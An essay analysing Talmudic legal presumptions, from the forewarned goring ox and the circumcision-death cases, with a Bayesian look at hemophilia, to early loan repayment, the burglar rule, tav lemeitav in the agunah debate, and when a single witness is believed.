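As the Gemara explains them, Shammai and Hillel would both agree with the Sages about the pool. They would disagree with each other about a woman without a fixed cycle who examined herself on day 0, handled teruma on days 5 and 20, and found blood on day 30. Shammai would treat all the teruma as pure, and Hillel would treat all of it as doubtful. The Sages would also treat it as pure, because she last handled it more than 24 hours before finding the blood.

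Each of these views treats day 5 and day 20 alike, though the pool may have been valid on one and not on the other. Suppose it leaked steadily, losing 4 se'a over the 30 days. It would have fallen from 42 se'a to 40 on day 15. On day 5 it would have held about 41.3 se'a and been valid, and on day 20 about 39.3 and been invalid. Rabbi Akiva's ruling would then be wrong about the person who immersed on day 5, and Rabbi Tarfon's about the person who immersed on day 20.

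The two measurements do not show that the leak was steady. If a worker took out 4 se'a on day 29, both immersions were valid. If the pool cracked on day 1 and lost the 4 se'a at once, neither was. The strict ruling avoids accepting an invalid immersion, but people may have to burn teruma that was pure all along.

The doubt might be narrowed as it is for the barrel, where on Hadran's reading the contents are certainly wine for the first three days. If the owner knew that his pool never lost more than a fifth of a se'a a day, it could not have fallen below 40 se'a before day 10. The immersion on day 5 would then not be in doubt, though the one on day 20 still would be.

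## Presumptions created by repetition

A series of similar events can give a person or an animal a new status, whereas the prior-status presumption carries an old status forward. The new status replaces the old one and lasts until something ends it. The Torah's example is an ox that gores.

### The forewarned ox

In Exodus 21:35, one man's ox kills another's, and the owners sell the live ox and split both the money and the carcass. Rabbis derive from this that an owner pays half the damage if his ox has no record of goring. They call such an ox harmless (*tam*). The next verse concerns an ox with a known record of goring, whose owner failed to guard it. That ox is called forewarned (*mu'ad*), and its owner pays for all the damage.

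The source of payment also differs. Under Mishnah Bava Kamma 1:4 (Perseids, *Mishnah Tractate Bava Qamma*), the victim of a harmless ox can collect only from the ox itself, while the owner of a forewarned ox pays from his best property. Suppose an ox worth 100 coins does 300 coins of damage. If the ox was harmless, its owner owes half the damage, or 150, but the victim can collect only the ox's value of 100. If it was forewarned, the victim gets the full 300.

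Rabbis disagreed about what makes an ox forewarned and what makes it harmless again. The Mishnah has two opinions (2:4, in Hadran's *Bava Kamma 23*), and a baraita in Hadran's *Bava Kamma 24* adds two more.

| Rabbi | Becomes forewarned | Becomes harmless again |
|---|---|---|
| Yehuda | Gores on three days | Goes three days without goring |
| Meir | Gores three times, even in one day | Lets children handle it without goring |
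| Yosei | Gores on three days | Lets children handle it without goring |
| Shimon | Gores three times, even in one day | Goes three days without goring |

Rabbi Meir argued that if gorings spread over several days are enough, gorings close together should be more than enough. His opponents pointed out that a woman who bleeds outside her period becomes a zava if she bleeds on three consecutive days, but not if she bleeds three times in one day. He answered that the Torah has a special rule for the zava. Taragin, in *Is the Mu'ad Process Purely Empirical?*, reports a better defense of Rabbi Yehuda from some early authorities, who thought an ox that gores three times in one day may only be ill or having a bad day. Three gorings with one passing cause reveal little more about the ox than a single goring would.

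Rav Nachman ruled like Rabbi Yosei. Rava pointed out that Rav Nachman could just as well have followed Rabbi Shimon, who combines the same two opinions the other way round. Rav Nachman replied only that Rabbi Yosei's reasoning was sound.

It is also unclear when full payment begins. Exodus 21:36 describes an ox known to have gored "from yesterday and the day before yesterday." Abaye counted three earlier days in this phrase, so the owner first pays in full for the fourth goring. Rava counted two, so the owner first pays in full for the third.

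### How far the status reaches and how it ends

An ox may be forewarned only for the pattern it has shown. In Hadran's *Bava Kamma 37*, the owner of an ox that gores only on the Sabbath pays full damages on the Sabbath and half damages on weekdays. An ox that gores every second ox it meets is forewarned for every second ox, and one that has gored an ox, a donkey and a camel is forewarned for all of them.

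Rav Zevid and Rav Pappa disagreed about an ox that has gored three oxen and has no record with other animals. Rav Zevid treated it as forewarned for other species until it shows otherwise, while Rav Pappa treated it as harmless to them until it gores them. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion, Tosafot concluded that even Rav Zevid would not extend forewarned status from animals to people.

The same events can fit two patterns. Suppose an ox gores three oxen, then a donkey and a camel. If the third ox belongs with the first two, the animal is dangerous only to oxen. If it belongs with the donkey and the camel, the animal is dangerous to every species. The Gemara leaves this question unresolved, along with a similar one about an ox that gores on three Sabbaths and then on Sunday and Monday.

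Rabbi Meir's test for becoming harmless again seems harder to pass than Rabbi Yehuda's. An ox may stay quiet for three days only because nothing provoked it, whereas children handling it might well provoke it. An ox can also recover in part. The Sabbath gorer becomes harmless after three Sabbaths without goring. As Rav Zevid read the Mishnah, an ox forewarned for both people and animals becomes harmless to animals once it has stood near them three times without goring, even if it is still forewarned for people. On his reading, a rabbi named Sumakhos objected that an ox still ready to gore people cannot have reformed toward animals.

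### Sons and husbands

In Yevamot 64b, the repeated events are deaths. A baraita in Hadran's *Yevamot 64* describes a woman whose first two sons died after circumcision. Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi, who edited the Mishnah and is not the Rabbi Yehuda in the ox discussion, told her not to circumcise a third. His father, Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel, told her to circumcise the third, but not a fourth if the third also died. They disagreed in the same way about whether a widow could remarry. Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi forbade it after two husbands had died, and his father forbade it after three.

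Another baraita reverses their opinions about circumcision, so the rabbis of the Gemara looked for actual cases. Three sisters in Tzippori had each lost a son after circumcision, and Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel told the fourth sister not to circumcise hers. He might have told the third sister the same thing if she had come to him, so the case does not prove that he required three deaths. It may show only that deaths among sisters' sons count together. Rava concluded that a man should not marry into a family with epilepsy or leprosy if three members have had the disease.

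In another case, two sisters had each lost a son after circumcision, and Rabbi Yochanan told a third sister to circumcise hers. Rav Yitzchak bar Yosef brought a report of this ruling to Babylonia. Abaye warned him to be sure the report was accurate, since a mistake would put a child in danger. Abaye then relied on it himself when he married Huma, who had already lost two husbands, and he died as well. Rava was astonished, because Abaye used to call this Rav Yitzchak unreliable. Rav Yitzchak never went back to the Land of Israel to find out whether the rabbis there had changed their minds.

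Rava said that the law follows Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi in some matters and Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel in others. Two events are enough to establish a presumption for marriage and for lashings, while three are needed for an ox or a fixed menstrual cycle. The case of lashings concerns a man whom a court has flogged twice for the same offense. If he commits it again, the court shuts him in a cell and feeds him barley until his stomach bursts.

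Circumcision is not on Rava's list. Maimonides required only two deaths, whether or not the boys had the same father, and ruled that the third son should wait until he has grown stronger (*Circumcision* 1:18, in the translation on Sefaria).

### Why danger to life may need fewer events

Maimonides explains that danger to life overrides everything else, and that a boy can be circumcised later but cannot be brought back to life. Delay is therefore the cautious choice when circumcision might kill him. In the case of the ox, there is no obviously cautious choice, because a mistake costs either the owner or the victim money.

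This explains circumcision and marriage, but not the whole list. In the case of lashings, the presumption leads a court to kill someone, so concern for life would be a reason to require more events. The warning against families with epilepsy or leprosy also concerns health, yet it requires three cases. Rava himself explained the list differently, by pointing to anonymous rulings in the Mishnah that follow each number.

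The widow's status is also harder to lose than the ox's. An ox keeps meeting other animals, so it can show that it has changed, but a woman who may not remarry cannot show that her next husband would live.

### Whether the third event reveals a nature or creates one

Later authorities asked whether the third goring shows what the ox was like all along or turns it into a gorer. *Yevamos Daf 65*, a study sheet, collects several answers. Elchonon Wasserman, a twentieth-century rabbi, thought that one or two gorings might be accidents, but that three show the ox was dangerous from the start.

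Whether repetition reveals a condition that already existed can affect who owes money. A man who divorces his wife owes her the ketuba, the payment promised in her marriage contract. A woman who has no children in three successive marriages does not receive the third ketuba, because she now counts as infertile. If the three marriages reveal that she was already infertile in the first two, she should return those payments. The Gemara lets her keep them, since she may have become infertile only now (Yevamot 65a).

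Wasserman recognized this as a problem for his view. In *Kehilos Yaakov*, Yaakov Yisrael Kanievsky replied that infertility is a special case, because every woman loses her fertility with age. He also cited Tosafot, who held that the possibility of a recent change is enough for the woman to keep money she already has, but not to collect more from her third husband.

Shimon Shkop thought the early authorities had already disagreed about the question when discussing prayer. At the end of the autumn festival of Sukkot, Jews begin adding a phrase about wind and rain to the daily prayer. For the first thirty days, anyone who cannot remember whether he said it assumes he left it out, and after that he assumes he said it from habit. Meir of Rothenburg, a thirteenth-century German rabbi, said the phrase ninety times on the first day to form the habit at once, and compared this to the goring ox. Rabbenu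 Peretz, a French contemporary, thought this method did not work.

According to Shkop, Meir believed that repeated goring creates a nature in the ox, and Peretz believed that it only reveals one. The childless woman poses no difficulty for Meir's view, since she could have changed with the third marriage. But Peretz may have thought only that a person needs time to get used to saying a new phrase, which is how Joseph Karo explained Peretz's opinion in *Beit Yosef*.

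Repetition may not work the same way everywhere. Aryeh Koledetzky, whom the study sheet also cites, argues that babies who die after circumcision must have had the weakness from the beginning, whatever is true of oxen. In *Habit*, a reader who wrote to Avraham raises a similar difficulty about the widow, whose husbands' deaths may be a sign of something but are not a habit she formed. Nochum Partzovitz, another later rabbi, combined the two views. He thought three gorings can form a habit and also rule out the excuse that something unusual provoked the ox each time.

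Even if the ox was dangerous all along, its owner does not pay in full for the earlier gorings. One explanation is that he had no way of knowing. The Gemara asks a related question, whether the testimony is meant to establish the ox's character or to warn its owner. Suppose three groups of witnesses come to court on one day and describe gorings on three different days. Their testimony is enough to establish the ox's character, but the owner can say that he has only just heard about the gorings. The Gemara leans toward the view that the testimony is meant to establish the ox's character.

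Taragin suggests that making an ox forewarned requires a formal legal act, not just evidence of the ox's nature. He cites a leading Tosafist, the Ri, who counted only gorings for which the owner has to pay. Goring an ownerless animal would not count, although it shows the same aggression. Taragin also cites Maimonides, who held that only judges with the ancient form of ordination could create the status, so no court today can. A formal process would also explain why the Mishnah records no opinion that two gorings are enough, although Nahmanides thought Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi would have held that view.

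Still, the ox's nature must matter, since an ox that behaves well is considered harmless again. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Three Years of Chazaka on Land and the Shor Ha-Mu'ad*, Tosafot explain that three gorings prove an ox is violent. Its owner should therefore expect more damage and is fully to blame when it happens.

### The circumcision deaths and hemophilia

Modern writers often connect Yevamot 64b with hemophilia, an inherited disorder in which blood does not clot properly, as in Talmudology's *Yevamot 64b~ Circumcision, death, and Hemophilia A* (2014). Talmudology's *Yevamot 64* describes the boys as bleeding to death. According to the medical review *Past, present and future of hemophilia*, the Talmud exempted boys from circumcision if two of their brothers had died of excessive bleeding. The baraita mentions only that the brothers died, but the Gemara later explains that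 some families have thin blood that does not clot well.

The gene for hemophilia is on the X chromosome, so a healthy mother can pass the disorder to her sons by any husband, and her sisters may carry it too. This matches the case of the sisters in Tzippori and Maimonides' ruling that the boys need not have the same father. Circumcision is also a likely time for the disorder to appear. *Circumcision in hemophilia using low quantity of factor concentrates* notes that doctors in Africa often discover hemophilia through circumcision, because it is a healthy boy's first surgery.

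The remedy fits hemophilia less well, since waiting until a boy is stronger would not cure it. Talmudology's *Chullin 47b ~ Red Babies, Green Babies, and other Neonatal Colors* recounts Rabbi Natan's description of two women who had each lost two sons after circumcision. One woman's third baby was red and the other's was green, so he told them to delay circumcision until the color improved. Both boys survived their later circumcisions. They may have had a temporary illness, or their mothers may have carried hemophilia without passing it to them. The rabbis were probably dealing with more than one cause of death.

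### Two deaths or three, in numbers

Eisenberg (2022) describes the presumption as a belief that an event will happen again because it has already happened often enough. Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how often is enough. It multiplies the odds that an explanation is true by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the explanation is true than if it is false.

In an invented example, one mother in 5,000 carries a bleeding disorder. Circumcision kills half of a carrier's sons and 1 in 1,000 of other mothers' sons, so a death is 500 times as likely if the mother is a carrier (0.5 divided by 0.001). The odds that a mother is a carrier start at 1 to 4,999, and each death multiplies them by 500.

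| Sons who have died | Odds that she is a carrier | Risk to the next son |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4,999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.1 to 1 | 4.6% |
| 2 | 50 to 1 | 49% |
| 3 | 25,000 to 1 | 50% |

These figures support Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi's rule. After one death the mother is probably not a carrier, and after two she almost certainly is. A third death would add little information, and under Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel's rule the third son faces about an even chance of dying. Even two deaths may be too many to wait for, because after one the risk to the next son is already about 42 times the initial risk.

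The result depends on how often other boys die. If circumcision killed 1 in 50 of them, the odds that the mother was a carrier would be about 1 to 8 after two deaths and about 3 to 1 after three. Three deaths would then be the better test of whether she is a carrier, although the third son would still face about a 7% risk of dying. *Circumcision in Males with Bleeding Disorders* cites rates of bleeding in healthy boys from 0.1% to 35%, though most bleeding is not fatal.

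The calculation also assumes that the deaths have no other cause in common. If the same man circumcised both brothers with a dirty knife, the second death is much weaker evidence that their mother is a carrier. The same problem arises when an ox gores three times on one bad day. The calculation also leaves out sons who lived. Each son who survives circumcision roughly halves the odds that his mother is a carrier, so two deaths and one survivor give odds of about 25 to 1.

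Deaths among sisters' sons are weaker evidence, because a carrier passes the gene to only about half her daughters. If the sisters' mother had a 1 in 5,000 chance of being a carrier, and two sisters have each lost a son, the third sister's son faces a risk of about 23%. Rabbi Yochanan told a woman in that position to circumcise her son.

The calculation is much harder for the widow. Rav Huna thought that her "spring," meaning something in her body, killed the men who slept with her. Rav Ashi blamed her "constellation," or bad luck, which would also explain the death of a husband who died before the wedding or fell out of a palm tree. Neither explanation gives a starting figure, and in a period when many people died young, some women would have lost two husbands by chance.

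## Presumptions about how people usually behave

Some presumptions come from how people usually act, rather than from an earlier state of the case or a series of events. A court can therefore apply them to someone it knows nothing about. For example, rabbis presume that an agent carries out his errand. These presumptions differ widely in their effects. One about borrowers lets a lender collect money, and one about burglars permits a killing.

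### Repayment before the due date

When a lender sues over a loan with no written bond and the borrower says he has repaid it, the lender usually has the burden of proof. Resh Lakish, a third-century rabbi in the Land of Israel, made an exception for loans with a fixed due date. According to Hadran's *Bava Batra 5*, he ruled that the court does not believe a borrower who claims to have paid before that date. He added that lenders would be happy if borrowers paid even on time. Abaye and Rava disagreed, saying that a borrower sometimes happens to have money and pays early so that the lender will not pester him later.

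The Gemara looks for support for Abaye and Rava in a Mishnah about neighbors whose shared courtyard wall has collapsed. Each must pay half the cost of rebuilding it to a height of four cubits, about two meters. If one later says that the other never paid, the court presumes that the other did. This ruling would be obvious if the accused neighbor claimed to have paid when the wall was finished, so he seems to be claiming that he paid earlier, and the court still believes him. The Gemara rejects this proof because a share of the cost falls due with each row of the wall.

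Above four cubits, a neighbor owes nothing until he shows that he wants the extra height, for instance by building a second wall to roof the space between the two. The court then presumes that he has not paid. But he had a separate reason to wait, since he did not know whether a court would make him pay at all, so the case is weaker support for Resh Lakish than it looks.

Both proofs had been refuted, and later judges disagreed. Rav Pappa and Rav Huna, son of Rav Yehoshua, followed Abaye and Rava, while Mar bar Rav Ashi followed Resh Lakish. The Gemara rules for Resh Lakish, even when the lender is collecting from a dead borrower's orphans. Such a lender must normally swear that the father did not pay him, but if the father died before the due date, the lender collects without an oath.

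The presumption moves the burden of proof from the lender to the borrower, so the lender wins if the borrower has no proof. Even a majority (what is true in most cases) generally cannot shift the burden this way. A column in The Jewish Press (2018) explains that the borrower's heirs can still win with a signed receipt or witnesses who saw the payment.

According to another column in The Jewish Press (2018), the rule applies only to loans with an agreed date, on the assumption that the borrower asked for that much time because he needed it to find the money. The presumption no longer holds on the due date itself, because borrowers often pay that day. A lender cannot sue before the due date, so according to a column in The Jewish Press (2017), the presumption can help him against a living borrower only at dawn that day.

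Suppose a man lends 100 coins before witnesses, without a written bond, and the loan is due on June 1.

- The borrower dies in April, and his heirs say that he paid in March. The lender collects from them without an oath.
- The lender sues at dawn on June 1, and the borrower says that he paid in May. The borrower must pay.
- The lender sues on June 10, and the borrower says that he paid on June 1. The court believes the borrower.
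- The lender sues on June 10, and the borrower says that he paid in May. The Gemara raises this case and does not resolve it.

### The borrower who had a better lie

In the last case, the borrower could have won by saying that he paid on June 1. He can therefore ask, "Why would I lie?" If he had wanted to deceive the court, he would have made that claim instead. Rabbis accept this argument, later known as *migo*, in many disputes. The Gemara asks whether it can also override a presumption.

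Sefaria's *Bava Batra 6a* gives three attempted proofs. Two come from the courtyard wall and fail for the same reasons as before. Rav Acha, son of Rava, put the third to Rav Ashi. A man admits before witnesses that he owes 100 dinars. If he says the next day that he has paid, he is exempt, but if he says "nothing of yours is in my possession," he must pay. Rav Acha took the second answer to mean that the man had paid before the due date, so the court had ruled against him even though he could have told a better lie. The discussion ends with the Gemara's reply that the man meant there was never a loan. Someone who denies borrowing is also saying that he never repaid, and this man must pay because he has already admitted that he borrowed.

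The question is hard because the presumption is about how borrowers behave, while the argument depends on what liars would say. In an invented example, lenders sue 100 borrowers after the due date. Five paid early, 45 paid on the day, and 50 never paid but claim they did. Everyone who paid tells the truth. If 49 of the liars claim to have paid on the day and one claims to have paid early, then five of the six people who claim early payment are honest. If ten liars claim early payment, only five of 15 are honest. Early payment is equally rare in both cases, so a court cannot judge from its rarity alone whether to believe a borrower who claims it.

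### Denying a debt to the creditor's face

The same argument conflicts with a rule in the Torah. A person who admits part of a claim must pay that part and swear that he does not owe the rest, while a person who denies the whole claim does not have to swear under Torah law. Suppose a lender claims 100 coins and the borrower admits to 50. The borrower could have avoided the oath by denying everything, which seems to be a reason to trust him. Rabba, an early fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, asked why the Torah makes him swear (Bava Metzia 3a).

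Rabba answered that nobody brazenly denies a debt to his creditor's face. The borrower would like to deny all of it but lacks the nerve, so he could not really have told the better lie of denying everything. Rabba did not think the borrower was trying to steal the money. The borrower would also like to admit the whole debt, but he is stalling until he can pay, and the oath is meant to make him admit it now.

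This presumption only removes a reason for believing the borrower without an oath. It does not shift the burden of proof or determine who is right. If he swears, he keeps the other 50 coins.

The presumption also applies only where a borrower would be too embarrassed to lie. In one case, a man tells a dead lender's son that he borrowed 100 coins from the father and repaid half. Rabbi Eliezer ben Yaakov makes him swear about the half he says he repaid, but the Sages exempt him. The Gemara explains that, in their view, a borrower could brazenly lie to the son, so someone who admits to half the debt is trusted like a person who returns lost property (Ketubot 18a-b).

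Two behavioral presumptions can also conflict. Rav Nachman reported a rabbinic oath for people who deny a whole claim. The Gemara first justifies the oath by presuming that nobody sues unless someone owes him something. It then objects that nobody denies a debt to his creditor's face, which favors the defendant. It answers that the defendant too may be stalling (Shevuot 40b). That answer considerably weakens Rabba's presumption, since it suggests that a borrower who is short of money may deny the debt to his creditor's face.

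### The burglar

Exodus 22:1 clears a homeowner of guilt if he kills a burglar who is breaking in. Rava explained this by a presumption that nobody stands by while someone else takes his property (Sanhedrin 72a). The burglar knows that the owner will resist and comes prepared to kill him if he does, so the owner may kill the burglar first.

Here the presumption decides the matter before any court is involved, because the owner has no time to find out what the burglar intends. It also affects liability for damage, since a burglar who breaks a barrel on his way in does not have to pay for it if the owner was entitled to kill him.

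The permission to kill a burglar has exceptions. A son may not kill his father for breaking in, because the Gemara assumes that a father would spare his son even in a fight over property. Rav, a leading rabbi of the third century, also set aside the presumption about burglars because of what he knew about one man. He said he would kill anyone who broke in on him except Rav Chanina bar Shila, who he was sure would pity him as a father pities a son.

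### "It is better to live as two"

Resh Lakish is also the source of a presumption about marriage, *tav lemeitav tan du mi-lemeitav armelu*, "it is better to live as two than to live as a widow." Rabbis usually shorten it to *tav lemeitav*. Halperin-Kaddari (2004) identifies Bava Kamma 110b-111a as the passage later rabbis relied on most.

That passage begins with the rule that a serious mistake about what one is getting can void a transaction. The Gemara tests the rule on a widow whose husband died childless. Levirate marriage binds her to his brother, a leper, unless he releases her in a ceremony called chalitza. The Gemara asks why her first marriage isn't void, which would free her without the ceremony, since she would surely have refused it if she had known it would lead to this. It answers that we are all witnesses that she would have accepted the marriage, and it cites Resh Lakish.

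*Tav lemeitav* prevents a court from voiding a transaction. Taken literally, it means no woman could claim to have married by mistake, because the court would presume she wanted a husband whatever his faults.

Rashi took the presumption to be about the woman's choice of husband, whom she wanted enough to accept a small risk of ending up with his brother. Tosafot applied the passage even to a woman whose fiancé died between betrothal and wedding. *Chavot Yair*, a seventeenth-century German collection of responsa, explains the preference by sexual desire and infers that it does not apply to an impotent husband. It offers this only as theory and would not free a woman on that basis.

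Isaac Elchanan Spector, a nineteenth-century Lithuanian rabbi, dealt with a widow who had not known that her husband was impotent or that he had a brother, whom the authorities had deported to Siberia twenty years before the wedding. Spector let her remarry without finding the brother. Moshe Feinstein, the leading American authority of the twentieth century, held that *tav lemeitav* applies only when the husband is sound and his brother is not, as in the Gemara's case. It therefore does not cover an impotent husband, and he considered such a marriage void.

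Meir of Rothenburg also saw a limit to the presumption. He argued that no woman would accept a brother-in-law who had left Judaism, since he might force her to convert too, but he declined to rule that way because Rashi had ruled the opposite.

### Generalizations that need approval

Koppel treats majorities that rest on general experience as statistical laws. Applying such a law takes a good deal of judgment, unlike counting kosher shops. To presume that a particular child will grow up to be fertile, someone has to choose a group for the child and decide whether past experience of that group is a good enough guide. Experience of too broad a group may be irrelevant to the child, while too narrow a group may provide hardly any experience to use. Koppel concludes that rabbis must approve a statistical law before it can be applied, and that they also decide how much weight it carries.

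Koppel's examples are about parents and children, but his analysis also fits borrowers and wives. Feinstein and the authorities who opposed him disagreed about which group to consider. A court can ask what women in general would put up with in a marriage, or in a marriage without sex. Koppel's analysis also helps explain why the Gemara adopted the rule that people do not pay early, even though two leading rabbis described people who do.

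If a generalization has legal force because rabbis approved it, it does not automatically lose that force when people start to behave differently. But the rabbis approved it because they thought it correctly described what people do, and modern rabbis disagree about what should happen when it no longer does.

### Whether the presumptions can lapse

The answer matters little for the presumption that borrowers don't pay early. A questioner in *Learning from Presumptions* summarizes Avraham's view: the presumption depends on context, and a court should not rely on it to take money where people commonly pay early. On this view, the Talmud's lasting lesson would be that a presumption can be strong enough to justify taking someone's money, however borrowers now behave.

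*Tav lemeitav* matters more because of the agunah, a woman whose husband will not or cannot give her the get (bill of divorce) she needs to remarry. If a court finds that her marriage was based on a mistake, she does not need one.

Emanuel Rackman, an American Orthodox rabbi, argued in *One Man's Judaism* (1970) that the presumption no longer holds. In excerpts in Daat Torah's *R Rackman* (2014), he points out that the Gemara was willing to consider voiding a marriage over something nobody could have foreseen, and rejected the idea only because of a presumption about the widow's state of mind. He thought this state of mind had changed, because an unmarried woman's life was no longer so pitiable and most Jewish women would rather stay single than become agunot.

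Rackman built on Feinstein, who had freed a woman whose husband became mentally ill during the marriage. The man had had a similar illness before the marriage, although he seemed well at the wedding and afterward served two years in the United States military. Rackman thought that cruelty, including withholding a get, should also count as a hidden defect, because it often comes from a neurosis already present at the wedding.

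Joseph B. Soloveitchik, the most influential Talmud teacher in American Modern Orthodoxy, rejected this approach in an address to alumni of the Rabbi Isaac Elchanan Theological Seminary in New York. Israel National News dates the address to November 1975. Rackman later suggested that it was aimed at him.

In *Remarks Made to RIETS Rabbinic Alumni*, Soloveitchik argued that the rabbis' presumptions rest on permanent features of the human personality, "as changeless as the heavens above." He traced *tav lemeitav* to God's words to Eve in Genesis 3:16, "thy desire shall be to thy husband." He believed that women suffer far more from solitude than men do, and that no legislation could change this because it has nothing to do with women's status in the ancient world.

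His other argument does not depend on any theory of women. Many laws rest on presumptions, and he warned that rabbis who began to reassess them would destroy Judaism. He said that Jewish law can develop through new insights, but only by its own methods and not by adopting the values of the surrounding society. This argument is stronger, because if judges may drop a presumption whenever they think people have changed, whether a couple is married could depend on which judge the wife consults.

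Rackman had anticipated part of this. He conceded that his approach could make almost any marriage easy to annul, but replied that most marriages would be unaffected because a decent husband gives a get when the marriage ends. Where the husband is vindictive, he thought insisting on a get did more to discredit Jewish law than to protect marriage. His reply addresses the worry about marriage better than the one about judges.

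The claim that the presumptions are permanent is harder to defend from the Talmud. Abaye and Rava disputed Resh Lakish's rule about borrowers with an observation about spare cash, and two later judges followed them. They evidently did not think he had described something fixed in human nature. On marriage, the Gemara quotes Abaye's remark that a woman whose husband is no bigger than an ant can still set her chair among the noblewomen (Ketubot 75a). This seems to be about social standing, which Rackman thought had changed. Someone who accepts Soloveitchik's reading of Genesis could answer that standing was only one of the reasons.

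Halperin-Kaddari adds that later authorities had already given up at least one presumption about human nature, that a man who sleeps with a woman intends to marry her. She notes that the primary sources never call *tav lemeitav* a chazaka, and that Soloveitchik is the only authority she found who treats it fully as one. She considers *tav lemeitav* a piece of rabbinic reasoning with limited weight as evidence.

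She reads Spector and Feinstein as willing to adjust the law to changing social norms, but their rulings are more cautious. Both rabbis asked what kind of marriage the presumption originally covered, and neither relied on a change in women in the arguments she quotes. Soloveitchik could have accepted such rulings as new insights within the law. They support exceptions to *tav lemeitav* more than they support Rackman's claim that it has lapsed.

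The Jewish Link defends Soloveitchik by reading him as saying only that ending a marriage requires a get, not that a woman's nature obliges her to stay with an abusive husband. But a get is needed only if the marriage was valid, and *tav lemeitav* bears on whether it was.

In the 1990s, a rabbinical court associated with Rackman began freeing agunot in New York by declaring their marriages void. In 1998 J. David Bleich, a scholar of Jewish law, described other rabbis' puzzlement at the news. Annulment had long been recognized, he wrote in *Survey of Recent Halakhic Periodical Literature*, but it was seldom available to an agunah. *Freeing Agunot*, a defense of the court by the Jewish Orthodox Feminist Alliance (JOFA), replies that many authorities never treated *tav lemeitav* as a bar to such rulings. Besides Spector and Feinstein, it names Soloveitchik's great-grandfather, who wrote *Beit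 ha-Levi* in the nineteenth century.

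## Trust in persons and in what they say

Jewish law presumes that a person keeps the law and comes from a family of sound lineage until someone shows otherwise. Without this presumption of fitness (*chezkat kashrut*), people would have to investigate a butcher before buying his meat, or a friend before eating at his table. How much testimony a claim needs depends on the speaker's standing and on what people already know about the thing he describes.

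### Fit since birth, or like most people

One account of fitness treats it as a status a person has held since birth or adulthood, and the other bases it on an estimate of what people are like. Both give the same result for an ordinary stranger, but they can give different results once something unusual is known about him.

Ohr Somayach's *Finding the Filched Fowl* describes a kosher supervisor whose employer catches him stealing at nine in the evening. The supervisor still wants $150 for the first half of the night, arguing that he was presumed fit until then. If the presumption continues a prior status, he has a good argument, since he began the evening fit and the only known theft came at nine. If it is an estimate based on most people being honest, his argument is weaker, because the theft showed that he is not.

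In a ruling cited in Sefaria's *Choshen Mishpat 34*, Maimonides treats a scholar as a fit witness until someone disqualifies him, but treats a man with no learning and no manners as unfit until he is known to live uprightly. This is easy to explain if the presumption of fitness is an estimate of how people behave, and Maimonides expected such men to break the law. It is harder to explain if the presumption continues a status held since birth, because both men were innocent when they were born. But the disqualification is rabbinic, so the rabbis may have set the unlearned man's earlier status aside as a precaution.

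Doubts about lineage are harder for the first account to explain, since they often concern a person's birth, and nobody has a status from before he was born. Joseph Trani wrote that all Jewish families are presumed sound. That could be an estimate about families, or a status that each family keeps from one generation to the next. An estimate of character can also be evidence of what someone did, which matters for the mother and daughter of Ketubot 13a.

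### When one witness is enough

Disputes over money, cases that lead to punishment and matters of family status require two witnesses. Yeshiva.co's *Reliability Regarding Kashrut* adds that they must have no direct interest in the outcome. One witness is enough for ritual matters, such as whether food is permitted, and he may be the person who prepared the food. The Gemara at Chullin 10b applies this to a slaughterer who has checked his own knife. He shows the knife to a scholar before he begins, but according to Rabbi Yochanan this is only out of respect for the scholar.

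Rashi and Tosafot explained the rule differently, according to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Ed Echad*. Rashi pointed to daily life, in which the Torah relies on every Jew to tithe produce, slaughter animals and remove forbidden fat. Tosafot derived the rule from the case of the menstruating woman, because others rely on her own count of her days of purity.

In a discussion of divorce (Gittin 2b-3a), the Gemara limits the rule that one witness suffices for prohibitions. A get must be written for the particular woman it will divorce, and Rabba thought that people outside the Land of Israel did not know this. An agent who brings a get from abroad must therefore say that he saw it written. The Gemara asks why his word is enough and first suggests that the one-witness rule applies. It then objects that the rule holds only where no prohibition has been established, as with a piece of fat that may be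 either the forbidden or the permitted kind. This woman was certainly married, and sexual prohibitions require two witnesses in any case. The Gemara concludes that most people abroad do know the law, especially the scribes, so the agent's statement is only an extra rabbinic requirement.

The early authorities disagreed about whether one witness is enough to lift an established prohibition outside marriage law. An animal, for example, is forbidden until it is slaughtered. According to a column in The Jewish Press, Rashba would accept one witness's word that the slaughter took place, but Tosafot, the Rosh (a German authority who moved to Spain) and the Mordechai (a German compilation) would not.

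The stricter authorities made an exception where the witness himself could have removed the prohibition. All Daf's *When Can One Witness Permit Isurim?* explains that the owner of untithed produce is believed when he says it is now tithed, because he could have tithed it. The slaughterer in Chullin 10b can vouch for his own work for the same reason.

| What is known first | What one witness says | Is he enough? |
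|---|---|---|
| A piece of fat may be either kind | It is the permitted kind | Yes |
| Produce is untithed, and the witness owns it | He has tithed it | Yes |
| Meat is forbidden, and the witness had no power to change that | It is now permitted | Rashba: yes; Tosafot and the Rosh: no |
| A woman is married | Her husband divorced her | No, it takes two |

Tosafot's own source seems to favor Rashba, since a menstruating woman is certainly forbidden before she counts her days. The Ri replied that nobody else could testify about her days. He added that bleeding normally stops, after which immersion is in her power.

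It is also unclear why the power to change a thing's status should make a witness more credible. One explanation resembles the argument about the better lie. A man who could simply have tithed his produce has little reason to lie about having done so. Joseph Colon, a fifteenth-century rabbi known as Maharik, rejected the idea that a single witness can become more credible. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion, he argued instead that the power weakens the opposing presumption, because a status that one person can end at will is not very stable. On that view, someone else who saw the man tithe his produce might be just as credible as he is.

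The prohibition must also attach to the specific item in question. According to *Nimukei Yosef*, a medieval commentary, if the presence of a forbidden animal somewhere in the market were enough to require two witnesses, nobody could buy meat there.

A food's prior status can also prevail over a witness who says the food is forbidden. All Daf's *When Is One Witness Believed to Forbid?* gives the case of a man who handles someone else's pure food. He is believed if he tells the owner that it has just become impure, but not if he says this about food he handled on an earlier day. Abaye explains that the man could make the food impure himself only while he was working with it. Rava instead holds that the man is believed only if he reports the impurity the first time he meets the owner afterward.

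### How a person loses trust

The Mishnah bars anyone suspected of breaking a particular law from judging or testifying about it (Bechorot 35b). Jachter (2024), in *A Ba’al Teshuva Child Trusting His Mother’s Kashrut*, explains that a person who does not take kosher food seriously for himself has no reason to take it more seriously for others. Yitzchak Dvir, in *Berur ve-ne'emanut be-kashrut* (2022), objects that many people nonetheless treat the rule about one witness as permission to rely on anyone who says that food is kosher.

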